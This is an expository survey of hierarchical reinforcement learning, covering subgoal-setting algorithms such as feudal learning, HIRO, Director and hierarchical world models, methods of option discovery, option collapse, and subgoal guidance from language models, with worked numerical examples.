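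Artificial neural networks can learn to prefer routes through central places without having a separate level for subgoals. In *Learning to Decompose*, Li and McClelland (2025) trained small transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, to produce shortest routes through networks of places, including the 30 that Correa and colleagues had used with people. When several routes were equally short, the transformers tended to produce the one through places with higher betweenness centrality, even though all the correct routes had appeared equally often in training. Recurrent neural networks developed the same preference. Models trained on random walks or on routes that visit every place once did not, so experience of the layout alone was not enough to produce it.

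The preference was small, and it concerned whole routes rather than subgoals. Li and McClelland also trained transformers that could fill in the places along a route in any order. These models tended to fill in less central places first, unlike people, who name central places as subgoals. The models that produced routes from start to finish kept an internal record of the goal but held little information about places more than one move ahead. Training on efficient routes can therefore give a network a preference like the human one without teaching it to plan through intermediate goals.

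This makes subgoal choice weaker evidence for a built-in hierarchy. Prediction errors at subgoals and the recovery of whole sets of rules are stronger evidence that people represent more than one level while they work. But a recurrent network might also learn to separate these levels, as Botvinick and Plaut's coffee-making network did for routine tasks.

People's small amount of practice is harder to reconcile with learning from scratch. The transformers trained on the smaller networks saw about 3.8 million example routes, or nearly 13,000 for each labelled version of a network. The people in the experiment by Correa and colleagues made 30 long trips and some short ones, and nobody showed them the correct routes. They must have started with something the transformers lacked, perhaps an innate tendency to look for subgoals or a lifetime of finding their way around. Experiments on adults cannot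 easily separate the two.

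## Subgoals: a higher level that sets targets for a lower one

In the second main family of algorithms, the high-level policy outputs a target state, and a goal-conditioned low-level policy receives a subgoal reward for approaching it. Eppe and colleagues point out that when a high-level policy chooses among options, it instead picks a behaviour without specifying the resulting state.

In the four rooms, a high-level policy that sets subgoals could target any cell, not just a doorway. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that the set of possible goals can be as large as the set of states, whereas an agent has a finite list of options. A single lower-level policy can serve all these goals because it takes the target as an input, and practice at reaching one cell can help it reach nearby ones. But the high-level policy has far more choices, many of them useless or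 impossible.

### Feudal learning

Dayan and Hinton (1993), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, built an early version of this design for a maze of 32 by 32 squares. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on. Each area has a "manager", a learner that commands the level below, and only the lowest level moves the agent. A manager can order a move north, south, east or west, or a search for the goal within the current area.

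The system follows two rules. Under reward hiding, a level earns reward for carrying out its command, whether or not this helps the level above. If the command is "east" and the agent happens to reach the goal by going south, the lower level earns no reward. Lower levels can therefore learn to move between areas before the agent has ever found the goal. Under information hiding, each level has access only to the information it needs for its own choices. A manager choosing between quarters of the maze has no access to the agent's exact square, and the level below has no access to the command the manager received.

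The feudal agent was slower than flat Q-learning at first because it wasted moves on impossible commands, but it then learned much faster. The same pattern appeared after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. They made little effort to tune either method, so the size of the difference is not very informative.

They also identified two weaknesses. Lower levels have to learn to carry out every command, including ones the task never requires, and hiding details from the higher level can make its problem unsolvable. For example, if a wall runs through an area, the command "east" may work from one side and fail from the other, but the manager has no information about which side the agent is on.

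### How HIRO sets and pursues subgoals

HIRO, which Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) describe in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, applies the idea to simulated robots with continuous movements. Its main test robot has four legs and is known as the ant. The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. The high-level policy observes the state $s_t$ and outputs a goal $g_t$, a desired change in the robot's position and posture. The target is therefore $s_t + g_t$.
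2. The lower-level policy receives the state and the goal, and outputs forces for the joints.
3. After each step, the agent recalculates the goal so that the target stays in the same place: $g_{t+1} = s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}$.
4. The lower level earns a subgoal reward equal to minus the remaining distance: $-\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert$.
5. After $c$ steps, the agent stores the experience for the higher level, which then chooses a new goal.

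Suppose a robot moves along a line, $c$ is 2, and the high-level policy outputs a goal of +16 when the robot is at position 0. If the robot moves 4 units, the remaining goal is 12 and the subgoal reward is −12. If it then moves 3 more units, it ends at position 7, where the remaining goal is 9 and the reward is −9. The lower level receives these rewards from the first step.

The higher level learns from the environment's rewards. If $R$ is their sum over the $c$ steps, it moves its value estimate towards

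$$R + \gamma \max_{g} Q(s_{t+c}, g)$$

This resembles the update for a completed option, with a goal in place of the option. One neural network estimates $Q$, and a second learns to output the goal with the highest value, since the agent cannot try every possible goal.

### Why old experience misleads the higher level

Efficient learning methods store experience and reuse it many times. This causes a problem for the higher level, because the result of choosing a goal depends on the lower-level policy, which is still changing.

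In the example, the early lower-level policy covers a quarter of the remaining distance at each step. Suppose position 7 has a reward. The stored experience shows that a goal of 16 led to position 7 and earned the reward. Later, the lower level improves and covers half the remaining distance at each step, so the same goal takes the robot to position 8 and then to 12, past the reward. If the higher level keeps learning from the old record, it will keep overvaluing the goal of 16.

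HIRO repairs the record by replacing the goal with one that would make the current lower-level policy behave as the old one did. It keeps the positions, moves and rewards. For each candidate goal $\tilde g$, it compares the recorded actions $a_i$ with those that the current policy $\mu$ would choose in the same states:

$$\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \lVert a_i - \mu(s_i, \tilde g_i) \rVert^2$$

HIRO computes the sum for ten candidates: the original goal, the change that actually occurred, and eight random goals centred on that change. The candidate with the smallest sum replaces the original goal. The table shows one candidate of each type for the robot on the line, which moved 4 units from position 0 and then 3 units from position 4.

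| Candidate goal | Moves the new policy would make | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| 16, the original goal | 8 and 6 | 25 |
| 7, the distance covered | 3.5 and 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 9, a random candidate | 4.5 and 2.5 | 0.5 |

In the corrected record, a goal of 9 led to position 7. This is nearly right for the new policy, which would reach 6.75. The correction is approximate, but Nachum and colleagues found that it worked better than weighting old experience by how likely the new policy is to repeat it. That method is more exact, but its weights varied too much to be useful.

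In one test of HIRO, the ant has to walk around a block and push it aside, because heading straight for the target pushes the block into its path. HIRO succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 99% in a simpler maze and 66% in a task where the ant had to push a block into a gap and walk across it. A flat version of the agent made almost no progress. HIRO without relabelling did quite well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on the two with movable blocks.

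Nachum and colleagues also tried training the lower level first and then freezing it, so that old experience stayed valid. This worked worse than HIRO in the navigation tasks, where the ant needs different skills at different stages. It worked better in a simpler task of gathering apples, which suggests that relabelling doesn't fully solve the problem of outdated experience. The navigation tasks rewarded the ant at every step for being near the target, so the results don't show that HIRO can cope with rare rewards. Later experiments examined which features of the hierarchy produced the gains.

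### Learning as if the lower level were perfect

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) presents Hierarchical Actor-Critic, which trains each higher level as though the levels below could already reach their subgoals. If the high-level policy sets position 16 as the subgoal and the robot reaches 7, the agent stores the experience as though the subgoal had been 7.

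This record doesn't yet match the improved lower level in the example, which would reach only 5.25 if given 7 as its subgoal, but it will once the lower level has finished learning. Hindsight therefore lets the higher level learn which subgoals lead to the final goal without waiting for the lower level. HIRO's corrected record nearly matches the lower level now but will go out of date as the lower level improves.

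Levy and colleagues use hindsight for the final goal too. Suppose a robot is trying to reach a flag and stops somewhere else after five subgoals. Each high-level decision earns −1 until the robot reaches the flag, so all five decisions earn −1. The agent then copies the experience and replaces the flag with the stopping place as the goal. The last decision in the copy earns 0, which gives the high-level policy an example of success. The lower level learns from similar copies of its own attempts.

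With hindsight alone, the agent records only places that the robot reached, so it never learns that distant subgoals are impossible. If its network overestimates their value, the high-level policy will start choosing them. Levy and colleagues therefore have the agent test some of its subgoals. During a test, the lower levels follow their current policies without the usual random exploration. If they don't reach the subgoal within, say, five moves, the higher level receives a penalty of −5. The agent learned less well without these tests. It also learned less well if it applied penalties during random exploration, when a miss might be due to chance.

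In every task, agents with three levels beat agents with two, which beat flat agents. The two-level version beat HIRO in all three tasks used to compare them. However, the two methods differ in several ways, including HIRO's lack of hindsight for final goals, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the relabelling rule. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared relabelling rules in a U-shaped ant maze and found that HIRO's worked better. Neither rule is clearly superior across tasks.

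### What a subgoal should describe

A target position is easy to specify when the agent knows its coordinates. Specifying a target is harder when the agent has only a camera image, because two images can differ in thousands of pixels that are irrelevant to the task.

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) has the higher level set subgoals as directions in a learned description of the state, rather than as places to reach. The same direction can be useful from many starting points. The lower level earns the task reward as well as the subgoal reward, which relaxes Dayan and Hinton's rule of reward hiding.

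When Nachum and colleagues replaced HIRO's raw positions with a learned description, success fell to zero in all three navigation tasks. A learned description is uninformative at first and keeps changing during training, while raw positions keep the same meaning. They tested their own reconstruction of one part of FeUdal Networks, on tasks where accurate positions were available, so we can infer little from this about learning from images.

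*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced Director, an agent that learns from images. It learns a world model that summarises what Director has seen as 1,024 numbers and predicts how they will change. Choosing all 1,024 numbers for each subgoal would be very difficult, so another network compresses them into eight choices with eight possible values each. This still allows $8^8$, or about 17 million, subgoals.

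The high-level policy chooses one of these codes every eight steps, and a decoder turns it into a full target $g$. The lower level is rewarded for matching the target in both direction and size:

$$r = \frac{g \cdot s_{t+1}}{m^2}, \qquad m = \max(\lVert g \rVert, \lVert s_{t+1} \rVert)$$

If the reward measured only direction, the lower level could stay near zero, where a small movement is enough to point in any direction. The higher level receives the task reward plus a smaller bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

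Director avoids outdated experience by training both policies on sequences generated with its world model. These sequences use the current lower-level policy, so they need no relabelling, but they can still be wrong if the world model is wrong.

Hafner and colleagues tested Director in four mazes. It received input from the ant's camera and body sensors, and was rewarded only for being at the goal. Director learned to solve all four mazes. A flat agent with the same type of world model solved only the smallest, and a flat agent with an exploration bonus solved none reliably. Another test required agents to step on coloured pads in the right order. With six pads, Director succeeded and the flat agent with the bonus failed completely. These results are strong evidence that Director helps when rewards are rare, but its exploration bonus also differs from the flat agent's, so the hierarchy may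 not explain the whole advantage.

On standard tasks that need little long-term planning, Director fully matched the flat agent only when the lower level also received the task reward. The subgoals alone sometimes lacked necessary detail. Hafner and colleagues suggest letting a subgoal specify only the relevant parts of the state and replacing it when the agent reaches it, rather than every eight steps.

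### Planning with two world models

Director's world model still predicts one step at a time. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) adds a second model that predicts further ahead at each step, similar to a design that Yann LeCun proposed for general agents. The system, HWM, learns both models from recordings of past behaviour. It has no reward function or trained policy, so it is closer to planning than to reinforcement learning, but it uses subgoals in the same way.

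The higher-level planner receives a picture of the desired result and searches for a sequence of macro-actions that the long-range model predicts will lead there. A macro-action is a short list of numbers that summarises a stretch of movement, not a fixed list of moves. The first state the model predicts along the way becomes the subgoal. The lower-level planner then uses the short-range model to find movements that reach it. After acting, the system observes the result and plans again.

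The next table compares HWM with flat planners that use the same type of short-range model. The arm task uses a real robot, and the other tasks are simulated.

| Task | Flat planner | HWM |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm moves a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Robot arm moves a box | 0% | 60% |
| Robot arm opens or closes a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Push a T-shaped block, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Push the block, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
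| New maze, goal 5–8 cells away | 100% | 100% |
| New maze, goal 13–16 cells away | 44% | 83% |

The flat planner cannot move the cup because it tries to make the scene look more like the goal picture immediately. The arm may first have to move away from its final position to pick the cup up, which makes the match worse. A subgoal such as "hand at the cup" makes that detour worthwhile. The task can also be solved without hierarchy. A robot model that follows written instructions moved the cup 68% of the time, although it had far more training data and succeeded with the box only 36% of the time.

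Longer jumps also limit the accumulation of errors. Suppose each prediction adds an error of $\varepsilon$ and makes the existing error 10% larger. After $n$ predictions, the total error is

$$e_n = \varepsilon\,\frac{1.1^n - 1}{0.1}$$

After 16 predictions this is about $36\varepsilon$, so a single long-range prediction could have 30 times the error of one short-range prediction and still be more accurate than the whole chain. In the robot recordings, the short-range model needed up to 16 predictions to reach two seconds ahead. It was more accurate than the long-range model up to one second ahead, but less accurate beyond 1.5 seconds.

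The form of the macro-actions also mattered. Success in the hardest mazes fell from 83% to 37% when the planner searched over complete lists of movements instead of compressed summaries. The remaining failures on the robot arm came mainly from poor depth perception and near misses, perhaps because the subgoals left out details the lower level needed.

### When search finds the model's mistakes

A planner that considers thousands of candidates will favour those whose results the model overestimates. If the model wrongly predicts that the arm can pass through a table in ten cases out of 10,000, those ten may look like the best plans. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes this tendency to select model errors as a main danger of planning with learned models. The planner may therefore give the lower level a subgoal that no sequence of movements can reach.

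*Mind the Gap* (2026) found this problem after adding a higher level to an existing world model. At longer distances, the search chose macro-actions that scored well under the model but produced poor subgoals. Restricting the search to macro-actions similar to those in the training data helped. With suitable timing, hierarchical planning then beat flat planning by 11.3% at medium distances and 14.7% at the longest distance in the block-pushing task.

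Other systems from 2026 also restrict or replace the search:

- *FF-JEPA* (2026) trains a network to propose subgoals and uses the world model only to reach nearby states, where its search is reliable.
- *SAGE* (2026) uses each proposed subgoal both as a target and as a guide to which movements the planner should try.
- *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (2026) keeps HWM's trained models but replaces the repeated search over macro-actions with a learned component.
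- *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) searches over the random inputs to a network that generates plausible subgoals. It outperforms earlier methods but takes longer to choose an action than systems with simpler models.

Staying close to the training data makes subgoals more realistic, but it may also exclude a good plan that requires unfamiliar movements.

### Learning options and a world model together

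A subgoal can also be a condition that many states satisfy, such as "touch the key". *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026) uses such conditions in a system called AgentOWL, which receives a list of goals in order of difficulty and learns an option for each. A new option can call earlier ones, so the hierarchy can have many levels.

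AgentOWL's world model predicts which goals will be satisfied when an option ends. A language model writes short programs that make these predictions, and the system learns from experience how much weight to give each program. To learn from less data, it starts by assuming that an option achieves its own goal and leaves the others unchanged. If no existing option is good enough for a new goal, the language model suggests another goal to achieve first, and AgentOWL then learns an option that starts once that goal is achieved.

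Each option combines a policy learned in the world model with one learned from real experience:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = (1-\epsilon)\,\pi^{\text{real}}(a \mid s) + \epsilon\,\pi^{\text{model}}(a \mid s)$$

Training starts with $\epsilon = 1$, so the world model guides exploration, and gradually lowers $\epsilon$ to 0. Errors in the model can therefore slow learning, but they don't permanently control the agent's behavior. Because the lower levels change, AgentOWL ignores episodes that used a sub-option with too little training and too low a success rate.

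Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested AgentOWL on three Atari games with rare rewards and on simulated block stacking. They counted an option as mastered when it succeeded in at least half of its recent attempts. AgentOWL eventually mastered more options than the flat agents or a hierarchical agent without a world model, though some flat agents were ahead early in training. Each result came from three runs. Removing the rule about unstable sub-options usually slowed learning, but made little difference in one game.

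Another experiment addressed Dayan and Hinton's concern about learning unnecessary commands. The researchers erased a trained agent's policies, kept its world model, and retrained it only to reach a key. Many sub-options on the route to the key improved substantially, but the irrelevant ones remained poor.

In the block-stacking test, agents trained on 15 starting layouts and were then tested on a new one. AgentOWL succeeded in all 100 attempts, compared with 73% for a flat agent. AgentOWL had already learned to lift the red block from every position and to place it on the green block in every position, so it only had to combine these skills in a new way. In one of the Atari games, AgentOWL reached three familiar goals every time from a new starting point, but only after it had learned an option for returning to the usual start.

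AgentOWL still depends on a person or a language model to provide the list of goals, and the computation needed for training grows with the number of goals. It also receives a list of objects and their positions instead of raw images. Its world model reduces the amount of experience needed partly because the goals and object lists already describe much of the task.

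## How an agent can find its own sub-policies

AgentOWL needs a list of goals to start, and Sutton and colleagues chose the doorways of the four rooms as goals by hand. Option discovery is the problem of constructing options, including their starting states and stopping rules, without such help.

Most methods fix part of each option in advance. Klissarov and colleagues note that designers often let options start anywhere and stop with a constant probability at each step, such as 1/10 for an average length of ten steps. The agent then only has to choose a subgoal reward for each option, from which it can learn the option's policy.

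One could define a good set of options directly, as the set of at most $k$ options that lets a planner find accurate values in the fewest sweeps. Jinnai and co-authors proved in 2019 that finding this set is NP-hard, so no known method finds it efficiently in every case, even when the agent has a perfect map. One difficulty is that an option's usefulness depends on the other options in the set. For example, a shortcut between two distant rooms helps little if another option already connects them.

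Most discovery methods therefore look for a simpler property that useful sub-policies tend to have. But a sub-policy can have this property and still be useless.

### States that many routes pass through

A bottleneck is a small set of states that the agent must pass through to reach a larger region, such as a doorway. In 2001, McGovern and Barto looked for states that appear on successful trips but not on failed ones. Their score for a state $s$ is

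$$DD(s) = \prod_{\tau \in T^+} P(s \in \tau) \prod_{\tau \in T^-} \big(1 - P(s \in \tau)\big)$$

Here $T^+$ contains the successful trips, $T^-$ contains the failures, and $P(s \in \tau)$ is the share of trip $\tau$ that the agent spent in $s$. The agent needs several successes before it can use this score, so the method does not help it find a rare reward for the first time.

Later methods use a map of which states lead to which. Q-Cut, from 2002, finds the cheapest set of links whose removal would separate the start from the goal. In the four rooms, a cut through the middle of a room breaks a link in every row, while a cut at a doorway breaks only one. Şimşek and Barto instead used betweenness centrality, which also predicts many of the subgoals people choose:

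$$b(v) = \sum_{s \neq t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest routes from $s$ to $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$. Both methods find the doorways.

These methods need separate, countable states and usually a map of all of them, and an agent that sees through a camera has neither. They can also select bottlenecks that don't matter. The door to a large, empty storeroom has high betweenness because every route into the storeroom uses it. In an open field, betweenness is highest near the middle, but going there first rarely helps.

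### Directions of slow change

Spectral methods assign a number $e(s)$ to every state so that neighbouring states have similar numbers but distant regions have different ones. They find these numbers with the graph Laplacian, $L = D - A$. The matrix $A$ has a 1 for each pair of states with a direct link and a 0 for every other pair, while $D$ lists each state's number of links along its diagonal. Multiplying $L$ by the list of numbers $e$ adds up each state's differences from its neighbours:

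$$(Le)(s) = \sum_{s' \text{ next to } s} \big[e(s) - e(s')\big]$$

An eigenvector of $L$ is a list for which this sum is the same multiple of $e(s)$ in every state, so $Le = \lambda e$. A small eigenvalue $\lambda$ means that the numbers in the list change slowly from state to state. The smallest eigenvalue is 0, but its eigenvector has the same number in every state and gives the agent no direction, so the method starts with the eigenvector of the next smallest eigenvalue.

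Consider two tiny rooms, one with cells A, B and C and the other with cells D, E and F. Each cell has links to the other two in its room, and a doorway links C to D. The second eigenvector, with $\lambda \approx 0.44$, is:

| Cell | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e$ | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | −0.56 | −1 | −1 |

For cell A, the sum of differences is $(1 - 1) + (1 - 0.56) = 0.44$, which equals $\lambda$ times A's value of 1.

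*Inter-Agent Relative Representations for Multi-Agent Option Discovery* (2025) gives the usual subgoal reward for a move as $e(s') - e(s)$. The agent can also learn a second option with the opposite reward. Following this second option along the route A, C, D, E, the agent earns 0.44, then 1.12 for going through the doorway, then 0.44. It stops at E because no further move would earn anything. The agent gets its largest reward for going through the doorway, although nobody has told it where the doorway is.

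In the four rooms, a bottleneck option stops in the doorway, while an option based on a slow direction continues to the far side of the next room. Moving the agent across the building this way is useful for exploration. Jinnai and co-authors showed that an option linking the two most distant states on the second eigenvector reduces an upper bound on the time a random walk needs to visit every state. But if the goal is a doorway, the agent will overshoot it.

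An agent that sees images cannot list every state, so it has to estimate the eigenvectors with a neural network. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) does this in an agent called Wayfarer, which learns everything while playing. One network estimates the eigenvectors, another learns a pair of options for each, and a third learns from the game's reward when to use an option or a primitive action.

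Some things on the screen change slowly whatever the agent does, such as a countdown timer or passing traffic. An option based on the timer would collect reward even if the agent did nothing. To avoid this, Wayfarer also trains its eigenvector network to predict, from two screens some steps apart, which action the agent took first. The timer doesn't help with this prediction, so the network learns to focus on things the agent can control.

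On ten Atari games known for difficult exploration or credit assignment, Wayfarer outperformed the flat agents Rainbow and IQN and matched DreamerV3, which uses a world model and plays several copies of a game at once. In *Private Eye*, after 6% of training, one option had learned to reach a gun that is important to the case. Reaching it with primitive actions takes about 600 correct decisions.

Lintunen and Machado also compared Wayfarer with a version that had no options. The options multiplied its median score across games by 2.51 but its mean score by only 1.21, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on how one averages the games. Skilful movement was not always useful. In *Pitfall!*, one option learned to leap over holes and climb out after falling in, but neither Wayfarer nor the other agents scored above zero.

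### Skills that an observer can tell apart

Another approach is to learn skills that lead to different places. At the start of each attempt, the agent draws a skill number $z$ at random and gives it to a shared policy. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess $z$ from the states the agent visits. The agent tries to maximise the mutual information between skills and states:

$$I(s;z) = H(z) - H(z \mid s)$$

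$H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the skill before seeing a state, and $H(z \mid s)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In a 2019 method called Diversity is All You Need, this becomes the subgoal reward

$$r^z(s) = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing the skill and $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to it.

Suppose the agent has four equally likely skills in the four rooms. If each skill stays in a different room, the discriminator can always identify it, and the reward is $\log 1 - \log 0.25 \approx 1.39$ per step. But four skills that stand still in four neighbouring cells earn the same reward. They may earn more in total, because a skill that walks to another room first crosses cells that other skills also use, where the discriminator is less certain. The discriminator is also less certain in unfamiliar cells, because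 it has not yet learned which skill goes there.

Klissarov and colleagues confirm that these methods tend to produce skills that cover only a small area. One remedy adds a novelty bonus to offset the discriminator's uncertainty. Another, Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery, favours skills that cause large changes in the state. DADS addresses a different problem by rewarding skills with predictable results, which makes them easier to combine in a plan.

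The designer still has to choose the number of skills, the state description, and often how long each skill lasts. If the state description includes the angle of a robot's arm, the robot could produce four distinct skills by holding its arm at four angles, even if the task is to cross the building.

### Options chained backwards from the goal

Skill chaining works backward from the goal, so every option it finds helps the agent get there. Suppose the goal is in the middle of the lower-right room. The agent first learns an option that reaches the goal, and learns the area from which that option usually succeeds. That area becomes the subgoal of a second option, and the area from which the second option usually succeeds becomes the subgoal of a third. The process ends when one of these areas includes the agent's starting point.

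The agent can learn from single steps where an option is reliable. If $\mathcal{I}(s,o)$ is the estimated probability that option $o$ will succeed from state $s$, then after a move to $s'$ the agent shifts this estimate towards

$$g_o(s') + \big(1 - g_o(s')\big)\,\mathcal{I}(s',o)$$

where $g_o(s')$ is 1 if $s'$ satisfies the subgoal and 0 otherwise. An agent that is one step from a state with a 90% chance of success therefore learns that its own chance is also about 90%. Small failure rates add up along the chain.

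Skill chaining needs a yes-or-no test for the goal, and the agent must first reach the goal through exploration or a demonstration. The resulting options also suit only that goal. If the goal moves to the upper-left room, the chain takes the agent to the wrong side of the building. A later method, deep skill graphs, builds chains between many newly discovered states, which gives the agent a network of routes.

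### Ignoring irrelevant parts of a subgoal

A subgoal can also be too specific. If an agent picks up a key while an enemy is on the left of the screen, it may learn to recreate the whole scene, including the enemy's position. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) argues that most discovery methods have this problem.

Their agent looks for states that are much more novel than the ones around them. In the simplest version, it compares such a state with a more familiar one, replaces one feature of the image at a time with its familiar version, and estimates the novelty again. If replacing the key makes the scene familiar but replacing the enemy makes no difference, the subgoal includes only the key. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a more complex game, the agent instead uses the network's gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to the novelty.

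Bagaria and colleagues tested the agent on two grid tasks, one with a locked door and one with a taxi, and on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had the best final performance in all three. A hierarchical agent whose subgoals had to match the whole image beat a flat novelty-seeking agent only in the locked-door task. The two hierarchical agents otherwise found subgoals in the same way, so this is good evidence that ignoring irrelevant details helps.

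The method relies on existing computer vision tools, including a pretrained model for *Montezuma's Revenge*, to divide the image into objects. It also produces some useless subgoals, because a moving enemy can make a scene novel even if the agent cannot control where the enemy goes. One subgoal required picking up a key with exactly one life left.

### Learning options from the task reward

The methods so far create a separate reward for each option. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) instead trains the options directly on the task reward. The designer chooses the number of options and lets each one start in any state, and the agent learns how they act and when they stop.

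Two gradients guide this learning. If the policy of option $o$ has parameters $\theta$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s,o)\; Q(s,o,a)\big]$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $Q(s,o,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ while running $o$. This makes actions with higher values more likely. The termination function has its own parameters $\psi$ and follows the gradient

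$$\nabla_\psi J = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\psi \beta_\psi(s',o)\,\big(Q(s',o) - V(s')\big)\big]$$

This comes from the value of arriving in $s'$ with the option still running, which is $(1-\beta)Q(s',o) + \beta V(s')$. Raising $\beta$ changes that value by $V(s') - Q(s',o)$ per unit of $\beta$. If continuing is worth 0.6 and choosing afresh is worth 0.5, the agent lowers the probability of stopping, and if the values are swapped, the agent raises it. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) compares this to the interruption rule, which stops an option when choosing afresh is worth more than continuing.

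In some experiments, Option-Critic learned to end options at bottlenecks, even though its objective has no term for them. However, it needs informative rewards, and neither of its gradients can improve the options until the agent has reached the goal once.

### Option collapse

Option-Critic can also learn options that are no longer useful as options, a problem called option collapse. Either every option lasts a single step, so the agent is effectively flat, or one option handles the whole task, so the high-level policy makes no further choices.

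The termination gradient helps explain the first form. Suppose the high-level policy always picks the option with the highest value, so $V(s') = \max_{o'} Q(s',o')$. Then $Q(s',o) - V(s')$ is never positive, so the gradient can raise the probability of stopping but never lower it. Each time random error makes another option look slightly better, the current option becomes more likely to stop, and these increases accumulate.

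A single option can take over if it performs slightly better early in training. The high-level policy then chooses it more often, which gives it more practice and increases its lead. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) points out that options trained only to maximise return tend to disappear, because primitive actions are enough to solve the task.

The usual remedy is the fixed penalty for ending an option, known as the deliberation cost $\eta$. It adds a margin to the comparison:

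$$Q(s',o) - V(s') + \eta$$

With $\eta = 0.05$, an option that is 0.03 worse than the alternative becomes less likely to stop, while one that is 0.10 worse becomes more likely to stop. If $\eta$ is too large, however, the first option may never stop, which is the other form of collapse.

Other remedies change what the agent learns about each option:

- The termination critic trains an option to end in a predictable place. In the four rooms, an option that always ends at the east door does better than one that ends at either of two doors. But always ending in the same useless corner would score just as well.
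- Interest functions let the agent learn where each option is worth starting. This encourages options to specialise, so one is less likely to take over everywhere.
- Some methods use two levels of learning. The inner level trains the options, while the outer level adjusts their subgoal rewards and stopping rules according to how well the trained agent performs. This usually requires a suitable collection of training tasks.

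Klissarov and colleagues still regard a general solution to option collapse as an open problem.

### Discovery from recorded behaviour

Recordings of earlier behaviour can supply examples of long tasks without new trial and error. Suppose a robot's recordings include reaching, grasping and carrying, but no labels for where one ends and the next begins. One family of methods trains an encoder to divide each recording into segments and give each segment a skill code. A decoder then acts as the sub-policy and tries to reproduce the recorded actions from the codes. The training objective is

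$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t,\zeta)\Big] - w\, D_{KL}\big(q(\zeta \mid \tau)\,\|\,p(\zeta)\big)$$

Here $\zeta$ contains the codes and boundaries for a recording $\tau$. The first term rewards accurate reproduction. The second, with weight $w$, keeps the codes close to a simple prior distribution $p(\zeta)$.

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a related approach to small crafting tasks. Its method adjusts the sub-policies and their stopping rules until they make the recorded solutions 99% likely or stop improving.

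Accurate reproduction alone does not guarantee useful skills, because a separate code for every action would reproduce a recording perfectly. A 2022 method called LOVE therefore favours skills that give a short description of the data. If the four moves in the four rooms are equally common, naming one takes 2 bits and describing a twelve-move trip takes 24 bits. Describing the same trip as two doorway options, chosen from eight equally common ones, takes only 6 bits. Using the same skill for every trip would take no bits, so LOVE also requires the skills to reproduce the recordings well.

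The common behaviour that compression finds is not always useful. If the person in the recordings always stops at a water cooler, "go to the cooler" will save many bits even if the agent has no use for it. The agent also cannot extract a skill that nobody demonstrated.

Relay Policy Learning (2019) skips the search for boundaries and treats every state up to 30 steps ahead in a recording as a possible subgoal. It trains a lower-level policy to reach these subgoals and a higher-level policy to choose such subgoals on the way to targets up to 260 steps ahead. This is simple and gives the agent many examples, but in the four rooms most of the subgoals would be ordinary cells rather than doorways. The designer sets the 30-step limit instead of defining what makes a sub-policy good.

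### Guidance from language models

A language model can suggest subgoals that people would recognise, such as finding a key before trying a locked door. It can also judge whether the agent has reached them. In the simplest version, the model receives an observation and a goal and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. This binary signal may give the agent too little guidance on the way to the goal.

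Motif, from 2024, asks the model which of two observations is better for the goal and turns its answers into a reward. A neural network learns a number $r(s)$ for each state so that the probability of preferring $s_1$ to $s_2$ is

$$P(s_1 \succ s_2) = \frac{e^{r(s_1)}}{e^{r(s_1)} + e^{r(s_2)}}$$

A reward difference of 1 corresponds to a preference of about 73%. In *NetHack*, a complex dungeon game, the resulting reward encouraged intermediate steps such as unlocking doors and picking up items.

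MaestroMotif (2025) uses this method to train several skills from descriptions in words. A language model also writes code that specifies when each skill may start and stop, and code that chooses among the skills. According to Klissarov and colleagues, the system could recombine its skills for new tasks without further training, and it significantly outperformed agents trained specifically for those tasks. But the language model provided both the judgements used to train the skills and the plan for combining them, so the result doesn't show that an agent could find such skills from experience alone.

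Language models can also write the reward itself as code. For "go to the east door", the program could return 1 if the agent is in the east doorway and 0 otherwise. Eureka (2024) gives the model a description of a robot task and parts of the simulator's source code. The model writes several candidate rewards, and Eureka runs a full training session with each. It then returns the best candidates and their training results to the model, which writes a new batch. Eureka produced better rewards than human experts, but it needs a lot of simulation, and the reward program must be able to read quantities such as the robot's position.

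Other systems find options through experience and use the language model only to make them reusable. In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), the agent explores at random until one of several listed facts about the world changes, then learns an option that produces that change. In a simulated office, the list records whether the agent has coffee, has mail, has delivered coffee and has delivered mail. When "has coffee" changes to "delivered coffee", the language model labels the option "act(coffee, office)". If the option succeeds often enough, the agent stores it under that label and can look it up in a similar task.

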